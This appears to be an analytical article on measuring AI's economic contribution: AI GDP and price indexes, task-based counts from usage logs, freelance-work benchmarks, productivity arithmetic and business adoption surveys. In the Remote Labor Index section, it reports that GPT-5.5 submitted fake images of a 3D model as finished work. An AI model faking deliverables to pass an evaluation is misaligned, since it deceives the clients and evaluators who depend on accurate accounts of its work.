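Training needs a different deflator because companies rarely sell the models they train. Korinek and McKelvey start from the quantity of computing used for training, which grew 3.1-fold in 2025, faster than spending, because newer chips do more computing per dollar. They then use an estimate by Ho and colleagues that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model of given quality by about two-thirds a year. Combining the two implies that training output grew almost ninefold. Averaging the growth of training and serving, weighted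 by their shares of spending, gives about 24-fold growth, which the paper headlines as "over 2000%" a year.

The chip measure may be too low because it counts only arithmetic operations, and newer chips also have more memory and faster connections, as Korinek and McKelvey point out. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

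Dividing computing costs by the prices customers pay mismeasures output when profit margins change. If a vendor halves its price by accepting a smaller profit, and serves the same users with the same chips, its computing costs stay the same but the deflator halves, so measured output doubles. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the method works only if margins are stable, and cite evidence that they have been positive but modest. Judging by Anthropic's 2026 figures, margins can move a lot within a year. A rising margin would make the method understate growth.

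### Why $31 trillion is not a share of GDP

Applying these deflators to each component, Korinek and McKelvey find that real AI GDP grew about 27-fold in 2024 and again in 2025. Measured in 2023 prices, it rose 744-fold, from $42bn in 2023 to $31.2 trillion in 2025. US GDP in 2025 was also about $31 trillion, but the similar totals do not mean that AI was producing as much as the whole country.

The $31.2 trillion is what the AI output of 2025 would have cost at 2023 prices, but nobody would have bought that much at those prices. Suppose a firm paid $1,000 for a batch of AI answers in 2023. If the price falls 16-fold each year, the same batch costs about $4 two years later. The firm now buys 100 batches for about $400. At 2023 prices, they would have cost $100,000, which the firm would never have spent.

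Changing the base year to 2025 shows the problem. AI GDP in 2025 is then $250.7bn by definition, and 744-fold growth means it was only $0.34bn in 2023. Growth is unchanged, but AI's supposed share of the 2025 economy falls from about 100% to 0.8%. A meaningful share requires both AI GDP and total GDP to be in the prices of the year being measured, which gives 0.8%.

### How fast prices are really falling

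Researchers disagree widely about AI prices, mainly because they hold different things constant. Suppose a model costs $10 and a new one with the same test score launches at $1. Korinek and McKelvey's index falls by 90% because it tracks the cheapest model in each tier. A matched-model index, which tracks the price of each model separately, does not change because neither seller has changed its price.

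Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used 21,024 posted prices and a scale of ability built from benchmark scores to estimate a hedonic (quality-adjusted) price index. For a given level of ability, the price per token fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The matched-model method, which Zhu notes the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses for software, showed a fall of only 7%.

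Other estimates are closer to Korinek and McKelvey's. Epoch AI found that the price of matching the original GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. For other tests and levels of performance, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. In September 2026, it estimated that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. Zhu describes that estimate as measuring the cost of completing tasks, which allows for longer answers. Zhu also reports that an OECD index covering text, images and speech fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025.

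The last column below shows how much AI output to users would have grown in 2025 if each rate had applied to Korinek and McKelvey's spending figures.

| Price index | Annual fall in price | Growth in output served |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and McKelvey, per token | 97% | 85-fold |
| Korinek and McKelvey, per answer | 94% | 39-fold |
| Epoch AI, per task | 92% | 31-fold |
| OECD, several kinds of AI | 58% | 6-fold |
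| Zhu, per token | 40% | 4-fold |
| Zhu, matched models | 7% | 2.6-fold |

The rates cover somewhat different periods, but that can't explain a gap this wide. The choice of models matters more. An index of the cheapest models falls too fast if many customers stay with expensive ones. Zhu's index weights every listing equally, so it falls too slowly if customers quickly switch to cheaper models. When Zhu weighted prices by tokens sold for 56 models with usage data from 2025, the index fell by 95%, close to Korinek and McKelvey's rate. That sample is small and comes from one marketplace. Weighting by tokens also gives cheap models more influence than they would have in an ordinary price index, which weights by spending.

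Longer answers can outweigh a fall in the price per token. If the price per token falls 40% and answers become 2.2 times longer, the price of an answer rises by about a third. Zhu's data on the price per completed task do not establish any decline, though they rely on token counts from a single measurement in summer 2026.

Current estimates of growth in output to users in 2025 are 4-fold or 39-fold, depending on the price index. This uncertainty doesn't affect the $250.7bn figure, which is calculated without a price index for AI output.

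### Test scores and economic value

All of the indexes with large price falls rely on benchmarks, and benchmark scores can rise without models becoming more useful, for example if test questions leak into the training data. Zhu found signs consistent with such leaks in six of the nine benchmarks that could be checked. Leaving those six out hardly changed the ranking of models, but in one version of the calculation it cut the estimated annual price fall from 59% to 32%. The estimate can change even when the ranking doesn't because a price index depends on how much better one model is than another.

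Even a perfect test would measure what a model can do, not how much buyers gain from it. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026), a blog post on the paper, objects that extra speed and power may matter a lot up to some point and much less beyond it. For example, an office that uses AI to summarize meetings gains little when the model can also solve physics research problems.

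Korinek and McKelvey concede most of this. They write that people use needlessly powerful models for simple tasks, and that production figures cannot show whether AI's potential will be realized. They reply that growth would be extraordinary even if they had "somewhat" overstated the improvement. They are right that even 4-fold growth is far beyond what other large industries achieve. But the difference between 4-fold and 39-fold is more than "somewhat", and economic forecasts based on the two figures would reach very different conclusions.

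### The comparison with semiconductors

Something similar happened with computer chips for decades. The price of a given level of performance fell so fast that the industry's share of GDP stayed modest while its quality-adjusted output grew greatly. Official statistics missed part of this growth. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2018) found that the official price index for microprocessors understated the fall in prices because manufacturers had stopped cutting the prices of older chips when better ones came out. Zhu sees the same pattern in AI, where new models account for nearly all of the improvement.

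The island's exports to the human economy grew 39-fold in volume but only 2.4-fold in value. Economists would call this a collapse in its terms of trade, and its customers got most of the benefit. Korinek and McKelvey compare this to "immiserizing growth", Jagdish Bhagwati's 1958 term for a country that produces more but loses the gain through falling export prices. The comparison is loose because the island's income still more than doubled.

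Korinek and McKelvey give an upper bound on how much growth GDP could be missing. If every improvement they measure had passed directly into final goods and services, real US GDP would have grown by 2 percentage points more in 2024 and 4 more in 2025. BEA (2026) put growth in 2025 at 2.2%, so growth at the upper bound would have been about 6%.

The bound depends heavily on the use of 2024 prices. AI computing was worth about 0.3% of GDP in 2024, and quality-adjusted AI production grew 24-fold in 2025. This increase would add about 7 percentage points to GDP growth at 2024 prices, but only about 0.7 points at 2025 prices. Averaging the two with the Fisher formula gives nearly 4 points, which matches the paper's figure. If the price index fell more slowly, the bound would be much lower. Korinek and McKelvey don't suggest that the US economy actually grew by 6%. They accept earlier findings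 that errors in measuring digital technology were too small to explain weak productivity growth.

Their concern is that growth in AI capacity could eventually show up in GDP, perhaps suddenly. Faster chips and free internet services helped people do things, so the gains were limited by how much people could do with them. An architect with a faster computer still had to design the building. If AI can replace the architect, that limit goes away. Buyers would compare the price of AI with a human salary instead of with last year's model. Prices might then stop falling so quickly, and GDP would reflect the growth in capacity.

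Prices in 2026 fit this explanation, but a shortage of chips while demand was booming would explain them more simply. Zhu's index did not fall between January and July, and Epoch AI reported in May that the cost of renting AI chips had risen about 30% during the year. The combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30bn to $105bn by August, according to Epoch AI. Customers may have begun to value AI as a substitute for staff, but Epoch AI attributes the higher rents to tight supply. If prices start falling quickly again once more data centers open, the shortage was probably the main cause.

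Anthropic announced that Korinek was joining the economic research team of its Anthropic Institute, on leave from the University of Virginia. The paper discloses the post and says that Korinek did this work for the university and the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a think tank. An AI company may benefit from a paper that finds very rapid growth in AI, although this one also discusses how governments could tax the industry. Readers can replace the main assumptions with their own, as in the calculations above, which is a more useful safeguard than the disclosure.

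### What the island cannot measure

AI systems earn none of the $250.7bn that the AI island produces. National accountants distinguish between what a country produces and what its residents earn, and the two differ widely in places where foreigners own most of the factories. In the extreme case of the AI island, people and their companies own all the chips and models, so its GDP is $250.7bn and its national income is zero. AI GDP would be the same whether AI agents made every decision in those companies or none.

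AI GDP also does not measure how much work AI does. Readers could easily think it does, because Korinek and McKelvey define it as the value creation associated with "AI computation rather than human brainpower". In the hypothetical firm from the first section, AI agents did work that would have cost $3m in wages, for a fee of $0.3m. AI GDP would include about $0.27m of that fee, after subtracting the cost of power and labor at the paper's rates.

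## Counting the tasks that AI does

Economists who want to know how much work AI does count tasks instead of payments. They split each job into tasks, weight each task by the wages or hours that go into it, multiply by the fraction of the task that AI does, and add up the results:

AI-performed share = (w₁ × a₁) + (w₂ × a₂) + (w₃ × a₃) + …

Here w is a task's share of all wages and a is the fraction of the task that AI does. The hypothetical firm's work consists of three tasks, which together would cost $5m a year in wages if people did all of the work.

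| Task | Cost if people did it all | Hours if people did it all | Fraction AI does | Value of AI's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | $2m | 80,000 | 90% | $1.8m |
| Bookkeeping | $1m | 25,000 | 80% | $0.8m |
| Client visits and sales | $2m | 40,000 | 20% | $0.4m |
| Total | $5m | 145,000 | | $3m |

AI does $3m of the $5m of work, or 60%. Weighting by hours gives 100,000 out of 145,000, or 69%, which is higher because AI does more of the lower-paid work. A researcher who counted the tasks that involve AI would get 100%.

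For a whole economy, most researchers take their list of tasks from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) counts 18,796 O*NET tasks across 1,016 occupations. Wages come from government surveys. Neither source gives the fraction of work that AI does, and researchers have used three measurements for it. Exposure is the part of the work that AI could do, usage is the part that people use AI for, and automation is the part that AI completes without a person.

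Suppose AI could process 80% of an accounting office's invoices. The office sends 30% of all its invoices to AI, and its staff correct or complete two-thirds of those, so AI finishes 10% on its own. An analyst who put the 80% exposure figure into the formula would overstate automation eightfold.

### What AI could do

*Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 estimate by Eloundou and colleagues that about 80% of American workers could have at least 10% of their tasks affected by language models. The share of all work affected could still be as low as about 8%, if each of those workers had exactly 10% of their tasks affected and everyone else had none.

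Exposure also depends on where the work takes place. For *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) had a language model judge whether the same tasks were exposed to automation in each of 124 economies. Their index covers robots and ordinary software as well as AI. The exposed share ranges from 3.3% of tasks in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. In low-income economies, 43.2% of tasks would count as exposed under American conditions but do not under local ones. Garg and colleagues suggest that automation is more feasible where firms have machinery, digital records and connected computer systems.

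Even a task that AI could do may not be worth handing over completely. Making an AI system fairly accurate is often cheap, but making it nearly perfect can cost far more. Many firms would therefore save the most by letting AI do part of a task and keeping people for the rest. Li and colleagues estimated this for computer vision, where they had good cost data. Firms acting alone would find it worthwhile to automate work that accounts for only about 11% of the pay for vision tasks. That share rises sharply when one vendor spreads the cost of a system over many customers, which is how most firms buy language models.

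Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) compares exposure with actual use. The company surveyed about 9,700 regular users of its Claude models and linked their answers to their usage. The share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could do in theory was generally higher than the share workers thought AI could do entirely on its own. The workers' estimate was higher than the share Anthropic saw people doing with Claude.

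### What people bring to AI

AI companies keep records of what users ask for, and at least five research projects have used such records to count tasks or work activities. The most recent company studies are Google's and Anthropic's. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, and Chatterji and colleagues (2025) used conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) made similar counts from public data.

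| Study | Sample | How it labels conversations | How it separates automation from augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A slice of each day's Claude traffic, spring 2026 | Classifiers for task, purpose, output and autonomy | Automation means the user gives little input beyond instructions and corrections |
| Iscenko and colleagues | 14.7m Gemini interactions, April 6–19, 2026 | Gemini summarizes and groups conversations, then matches the groups to O*NET tasks | Automation means the user asks AI to do the core of a task from start to finish |
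| Tomlinson and colleagues | 200,000 US Copilot conversations, January–September 2024 | GPT-4o matches each conversation to 332 work activities | Compares the user's goal with what the AI did |
| Chatterji and colleagues | More than a million ChatGPT conversations, 2024–2025 | Language models sort messages by topic, intent and work activity | Separates "doing" from "asking" |
| Somerstep and colleagues | 789,768 work-related chats from WildChat, a public collection | One model summarizes, a second finds similar tasks, a third checks the match | No split in the chats; a separate test runs an agent alone and with a user |

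In Google's sample, people used Gemini for work in 68% of occupations, which together employ 88% of American workers. But in the median occupation with measurable use, people used it in only 21% of tasks. They used it in at least three-quarters of tasks in just 3% of occupations. An early Anthropic study put that share at 4%, and Somerstep and colleagues put it at 0.4%.

These percentages depend on the threshold researchers use to count a task. In Google's data, a task counts once 25 people anywhere in the world have used Gemini for it during the two weeks. The logs do not record how often people did the same task without AI. If AI handles a tenth of the work in each task that counts, and all tasks take equal time, its share of the median occupation's work is about 2%. If it handles half the work, its share is over 10%. The logs are consistent with both cases, so researchers need surveys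 of workers or firms to choose between them.

Tomlinson and colleagues distinguish the user's goal from the AI's action. If a mechanic asks Copilot how to fix a gearbox, the mechanic's goal is to repair machinery, while the AI's action is to explain how to do it. A study that recorded only goals would count the repair as a task that AI did. In 40% of the Copilot conversations, the user's goals and the AI's actions had no work activity in common.

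Their "applicability score" for an occupation adds up, over its work activities:

importance of the activity × completion rate × share of conversations with at least moderate scope

Scope is how much of an activity AI showed it could do. Suppose an activity makes up 30% of an occupation, Copilot completes the user's task in 80% of the relevant conversations, and the scope is at least moderate in half of them. The activity adds 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.12 to the score. The activity would add nothing if it accounted for less than 0.05% of all Copilot activity. Because of this cutoff, Tomlinson and colleagues advise using the scores to compare occupations rather than as absolute amounts.

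The labels are uncertain. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, people who labeled the same Copilot conversations scored 0.51 with each other and 0.40 with the model. Many O*NET activities overlap, so often no label is clearly right.

The OpenAI study, by Chatterji and colleagues, avoids some of this by matching chats to broad activities instead of specific tasks. The most common activities included thinking creatively, documenting information, and making decisions and solving problems. Somerstep and colleagues found most of the same activities near the top of their list. In the OpenAI study, about 40% of all messages were requests to produce something ("doing"), and about half were requests for information or advice ("asking").

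Anthropic's June report classifies what each conversation produces. In work conversations on Claude's chat app and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the most common outputs were documents and reports (20%), explanations (9%) and email drafts (7%). A report may be finished work, but an explanation usually helps people do the work themselves.

### Automation and augmentation

AI automates a task when it does the task for someone, and augments the person when it helps them do it. Google and Anthropic report very different amounts of automation. Iscenko and colleagues found automation in fewer than 10% of Gemini conversations about non-routine cognitive work, such as creative design, and in more than a quarter of those about routine cognitive work. They report that Anthropic (2026) classified 45% of Claude conversations as automation and 52% as augmentation.

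Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions. Someone who tells Claude to edit an email, and then to make it more casual, is automating by Anthropic's definition. Google has separate labels for partial drafts and for review and refinement, and would probably put the email under one of those.

The share of uses that are automated also varies with how people reach the model. An application programming interface (API) lets a company's own software call the model, with nobody typing into a chat window. In a 2025 report, Anthropic found automation in 77% of business uses of its API, compared with about half of chats. Google's task data leave out paid API traffic, so its low figure mostly describes people chatting with Gemini and would barely include companies that run thousands of documents through it overnight.

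Automation can also rise without any change in the tasks people bring to AI. Anthropic rates from 1 to 5 how much Claude decides for itself within a piece of work, such as how to lay out a website. The rating doesn't cover decisions about running a company. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, averaged 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork, and about two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more when doing the same tasks. For example, the median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of messages in chat or Cowork, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt.

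None of these logs record what happens after the conversation. One user may send Claude's report to a client unread and another may rewrite every page, but their conversations could look identical.

### Tests on paid work

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI's work is good enough to use by giving AI agents 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. The projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human judges compare each result with the one a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

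When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of its freelance projects. In the July 2026 results, the completion rate was 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. AI still failed most projects, but the top score had risen more than sixfold in about eight months. These results predate Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

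*AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Fable 5 attempted only 218 of the projects because American export controls interrupted the test. If it had failed all the others, its rate would have been 14.6%, still well above the other models' rates. Its budget was up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for other models, because its tokens cost more. The testers also added a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for repairs, so some of the improvement since 2025 comes from the setup around the models.

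The same tests showed why human judges are worth paying for. AI judges rated GPT-5.5 nearly three times too high and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, and a judge could detect the fakes only by opening the model itself. The AI judges' errors are a reason to be cautious about Tomlinson and colleagues' completion rates, which come from an AI classifier, although those rates correlated strongly with users' own ratings.

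Scale Labs, which helped build the index, reports that its human evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. High agreement is easy to reach when nearly every project fails, since two judges who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time.

The automation rate also counts every project equally, although the median project took a professional 11.5 hours and the average was 28.9. If AI succeeded only on short projects, its share of the hours would be much lower than 16%. But 新智元 reports that longer projects were not reliably harder for AI on this test, so weighting by hours might not change much.

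AI has scored much higher on GDPval, an OpenAI test of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Somerstep and colleagues report that AI's work beat that of human experts more than half the time in certain occupations, while agents were completing under 3% of the freelance projects. The two tests use different tasks and standards. A freelance project can require several linked files in specialized formats, and a client may reject the whole delivery because of one bad file.

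Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both tests in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* and noted that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean that AI could take over a whole profession. An employee often has to find out what the task is before starting it.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on tasks closer to ordinary office work, using jobs their own research group does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each scored 65% on average against the standards the group applies to its staff. This score doesn't measure how much of the work the models finished, because a report that meets two-thirds of its requirements may take a person an hour to fix or may have to be rewritten.

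Somerstep and colleagues tested whether an agent does better alone or with a person. They had the model Kimi-k2.5 handle almost 5,000 invented requests from nine occupations. Working alone, it followed the right sequence of steps fairly well, with an average score of 4.08 out of 5, but got only about 60% of the software commands right. Help from a simulated user improved the sequence of steps but made the commands less accurate. Kimi also wrote the requests and simulated both the software and the user, so the results are weak evidence about real offices.

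### From tasks to output

Hulten's theorem converts a share of tasks into a rough estimate of extra output. If a task becomes cheaper, the economy's total factor productivity (the output it gets from a given amount of labor and capital) rises by about the percentage saved times the task's share of total spending.

Daron Acemoglu applied the rule in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that AI could do about 20% of tasks and that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, or about 4.6% of all tasks. He also estimated that AI would cut the cost of these tasks by 14.4% on average. Productivity would then rise by 4.6% × 14.4%, or 0.66%, over the decade.

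Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use the same rule but set out each factor separately:

productivity gain ≈ labor's share of income × share of tasks that AI affects × fraction of those done with AI × saving on each

In their middle scenario, AI affects 30% of tasks by the start of 2030 and people use it for those tasks 40% of the time, so AI does or assists with 12% of all work. Each use cuts costs by about 36%, or 0.45 in logarithms. Labor's share is 0.6, so the gain is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3%.

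GDP rises by 8.3% in the scenario, more than the 3% from productivity, because automated tasks need computers and other capital. The return on capital rises by 4.6%, which draws in about 14% more capital in the model. Capital receives 40% of income, so the additional capital raises output by a little over 5%.

Their productivity gain is nearly five times Acemoglu's because AI is involved in 2.6 times as much of the work and the saving on each task, weighted by labor's share, is almost twice as large. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios. In the mildest scenario, AI is used for just 4% of tasks by 2030 and GDP is 1.6% larger, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). That GDP gain is only slightly above Acemoglu's forecast. In the most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and GDP is 32% higher.

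The strongest new evidence is about how many tasks AI can do. Acemoglu's estimate of 20% now looks too low, because it relied on judgments about the models of 2023, which could not have carried out a whole freelance project.

The 23% is harder to update. It came from research on computer vision, and replacing it with Li and colleagues' newer figure of 11% for that technology would halve his result. But both figures were calculated as if each firm paid to develop its own system. A firm that subscribes to a language model avoids most of that cost, so the profitable share is probably higher than either figure.

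There is less evidence on the saving per task, and the 36% is an assumption. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that the company's staff produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts per person as they adopted AI agents. Anthropic builds the tools and has reorganized its work around them, so ordinary firms may gain less.

### Errors in the counts

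Each company has data only on its own users. About 30% of the people in Anthropic's survey worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of American employees. Computing tasks had the most weight in Anthropic's early index, while the arts had the most in Somerstep and colleagues' index. Somerstep and colleagues used chats from people who accepted free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing their conversations, and who may differ from paying customers. Combining the studies would give a broader sample of AI users but would still leave out everyone who works without AI.

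A conversation is also a poor unit for measuring work. Building an app with Claude typically uses more than 15 times as much text as getting an explanation, yet each counts as one conversation. A task's share of conversations can differ from its share of the work. Data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions in a study of researchers, but Anthropic estimated that it took 27.6% of their time, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026).

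Counting hours instead can overstate AI's share of the work. Wilmers and colleagues report that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. If all hours counted equally, AI would have done 86% of the company's work. Yet even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so much of that output probably goes unread. An agent can also spend an hour on a wrong approach with little consequence.

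Task lists such as O*NET describe jobs as people did them before AI agents. Anthropic's employees now spend time monitoring agents and building tools to track them. Suppose a team used to work 100 hours, AI takes over 40 of them, and people spend 20 new hours supervising it. AI does 40% of the work on the old list, but 33% (40 of 120 hours' worth) once supervision is included. Korinek and colleagues account for this by assuming that some new human tasks appear for every task AI automates. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that clients were combining tasks in new ways, which also makes a fixed list less accurate.

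The weights are also unstable, because a task takes up a smaller share of spending when AI makes it cheaper. Suppose a task accounts for 10% of spending and AI cuts its cost by 90%. Under Korinek and colleagues' assumption that buyers respond only moderately to price, firms would use about three times as much of the task, and spending on it would fall by about 70%. The AI-performed share then has at least three possible values, depending on how the task is weighted.

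| Weights | AI's share |
|---|---|
| Share of spending before AI | 10% |
| New quantities at old prices | 26% |
| New quantities at new prices | 3.4% |

The same problem made AI GDP look as large as the US economy when Korinek and McKelvey measured it in 2023 prices. Old prices are useful for estimating how much human work AI substitutes for, and new prices for estimating the task's share of the economy's current spending.

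Most of these figures come from companies that sell AI. Iscenko and colleagues say they found no support in their data for claims that AI is about to displace white-collar workers on a massive scale. That conclusion suits Google, and their data leave out paid API traffic, where automation is most likely to show up. Anthropic's 77% is less reassuring to the public, but it might appeal to businesses that want to automate. Microsoft has published its scores for each activity and occupation, though outsiders cannot check the conversations behind them. Somerstep and colleagues used public chats and have released their code, so anyone can repeat their count. But OpenAI supported their work with a gift, and many of the chats involve models as old as GPT-3.5.

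## What surveys and employment data show

Unlike usage logs, surveys include people who work without AI, but the results depend heavily on who is surveyed and what counts as use. Goldschlag collected estimates of the share of American businesses that used AI in 2025, and they ranged from 9% to 78%.

### Why adoption rates differ

The main official source for the United States is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The bureau sends it to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, and 10–15% respond. Until November 2025, the survey asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services", according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* by the software developer Willison (2026). The bureau then broadened the last part to "in any of its business functions". Under the new wording, the share of businesses nationwide that reported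 using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's page that tracks the Census data.

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, gives firms a list of eight AI technologies, such as speech recognition and text generation, and asks whether they use any of them for any purpose. It surveys only firms with at least ten workers and excludes some industries, including finance, according to the method notes in EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*. About 20% of these firms used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). Eurostat appears not to have published 2026 results by early December.

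The polling company Gallup surveys employees instead of firms. Its *Artificial Intelligence* reports that 16% of American employees used AI daily in August 2026. For *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the consulting firm McKinsey asked 1,719 people, most of them executives or senior managers, about their organizations.

| Survey | Latest round | Who answers | What counts as use | Weighting | Result |
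|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | September 21–October 4, 2026 | US businesses with employees | Use in any business function in the last two weeks | Each firm counts equally | 24.6% of firms |
| Eurostat | 2025 | EU firms with at least ten workers | Any of eight listed technologies, for any purpose | Each firm counts equally | 20% of firms |
| Gallup | August 2026 | US employees aged 18 and over | Use at work a few times a week, or a few times a year | Matches the population by age, education and other traits | 32% weekly, 53% yearly |
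| McKinsey | May–June 2026 | People in 97 countries, at all levels | Regular use in at least one business function | Each country's share of world GDP | Nearly 90% of respondents |

McKinsey's figure is so high partly because 36% of its respondents work for organizations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Weighting by GDP corrects for the mix of countries but not for company size. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Census rate among American businesses with at least 250 employees was 40.7% in the fall of 2026, less than half of McKinsey's.

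Surveys also find higher rates of AI use when they define AI broadly. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. The survey counted technologies ranging from language models to robots and autonomous vehicles. The executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. In Europe, an October 2026 survey found that 42% of small and medium-sized companies used "AI and algorithmic management", according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026). That is twice Eurostat's rate, but the category includes scheduling software that may contain no AI.

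When the Census Bureau broadened its question, measured adoption rose almost immediately from about 10% to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) had predicted a rise to about 45%, based on the pattern in Europe. Five times as many European firms use AI for any purpose as use it in production, mainly because marketing and administration are such common uses. The paper suggests that Eurostat's list of uses picks up some that a single general question misses. It concludes that the apparent gap in AI use between American workers and their employers was "mostly illusory", which seems too strong because the measured rise was only a fifth of the predicted one.

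The bureau has since changed the question again. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Since October 19, the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The examples also differ from those in the November 2025 version and now include forecasting, pricing and coding, which might lead more firms to answer yes. A change in the results after October 19 could therefore come from the wording.

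### One economy, two adoption rates

Suppose an economy has 100 firms and 1,000 workers. The 20 large firms employ 60% of the workers. Half of the large firms and a tenth of the small ones use AI.

| | Firms | Firms using AI | Workers | Workers at firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 20 | 10 | 600 | 300 |
| Small | 80 | 8 | 400 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 18 | 1,000 | 340 |

The adoption rate is 18% of firms, or 34% when firms are weighted by employment. The American figures are similar. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) estimates from the Census survey that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment.

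People easily confuse the share of employees whose organization uses AI with the share of organizations that use it. Gallup reports that 49% of employees say their organization has integrated AI, then restates this as 49% of organizations. In the invented economy, the same mistake would put the share of organizations using AI at 34% instead of 18%.

Neither rate measures how many people use AI. If half the workers at AI-using firms in the invented economy used AI themselves, a survey of workers would find a rate of 17%. Real worker surveys find much higher rates, so some employees probably use AI at firms that answer "no". Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of the American firms that answered "yes" used AI in three or fewer business functions.

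### From hours saved to output

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming ask workers how much time AI saves them. Their online survey represents Americans aged 18 to 64. Anyone who used generative AI for work in the previous week estimates how many more hours the same work would have taken without it, as the notes to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* explain. The share of all work hours saved is then:

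hours saved = share of workers using AI × share of their hours spent with it × time saved per hour of use

The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* has the newest figures, for the second quarter of 2026. In the previous week, 39.2% of workers had used generative AI for their jobs. AI assisted 6.3% of all work hours and saved time equal to 2.2% of all work hours. If users work average hours, AI assisted 16% of their time (6.3 ÷ 39.2). Each assisted hour saved about 21 minutes, or 35% of an hour (2.2 ÷ 6.3). The formula then gives 39.2% × 16% × 35% = 2.2%.

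These figures also give a rough estimate of AI-assisted output. In every 100 hours of work, people spend 6.3 hours using AI and do what would otherwise have taken 8.5 hours. Without AI, the same total output would have taken 102.2 hours. AI-assisted work is therefore about 8% of the total (8.5 ÷ 102.2), but the part that AI adds is about 2% (2.2 ÷ 102.2). Neither percentage includes work done by software that processes documents overnight without an employee, or by agents that have replaced people.

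The average user saves about 5.6% of their hours, or a little over two hours in a 40-hour week. That is almost the same as in late 2024, so nearly all of the growth in total savings has come from new users. This is surprising, given how much the models have improved. Newer users may save less than early ones, which would hide gains among the early users. The survey also can't distinguish someone who saves five hours from someone who saves twenty, because its highest answer is "more than 4" hours.

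In *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), the same economists estimated that the savings they had found for late 2024, about 1.4% of all hours, would raise the productivity of the whole workforce by 1.1%. At the same ratio, savings of 2.2% would raise productivity by about 1.7%. This is the total gain compared with having no generative AI, so it adds much less to growth in any one year.

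Even that gain depends on what workers do with the time they save. Suppose a surveying firm inspects ten houses a week, and AI cuts the time to write each report from four hours to two. The surveyors save 20 hours a week. If they use those hours to inspect more houses, output rises. If the firm has no more customers, it can cut the surveyors' hours and produce the same output at lower cost. If the surveyors write longer reports or go home early, the firm's accounts may not change.

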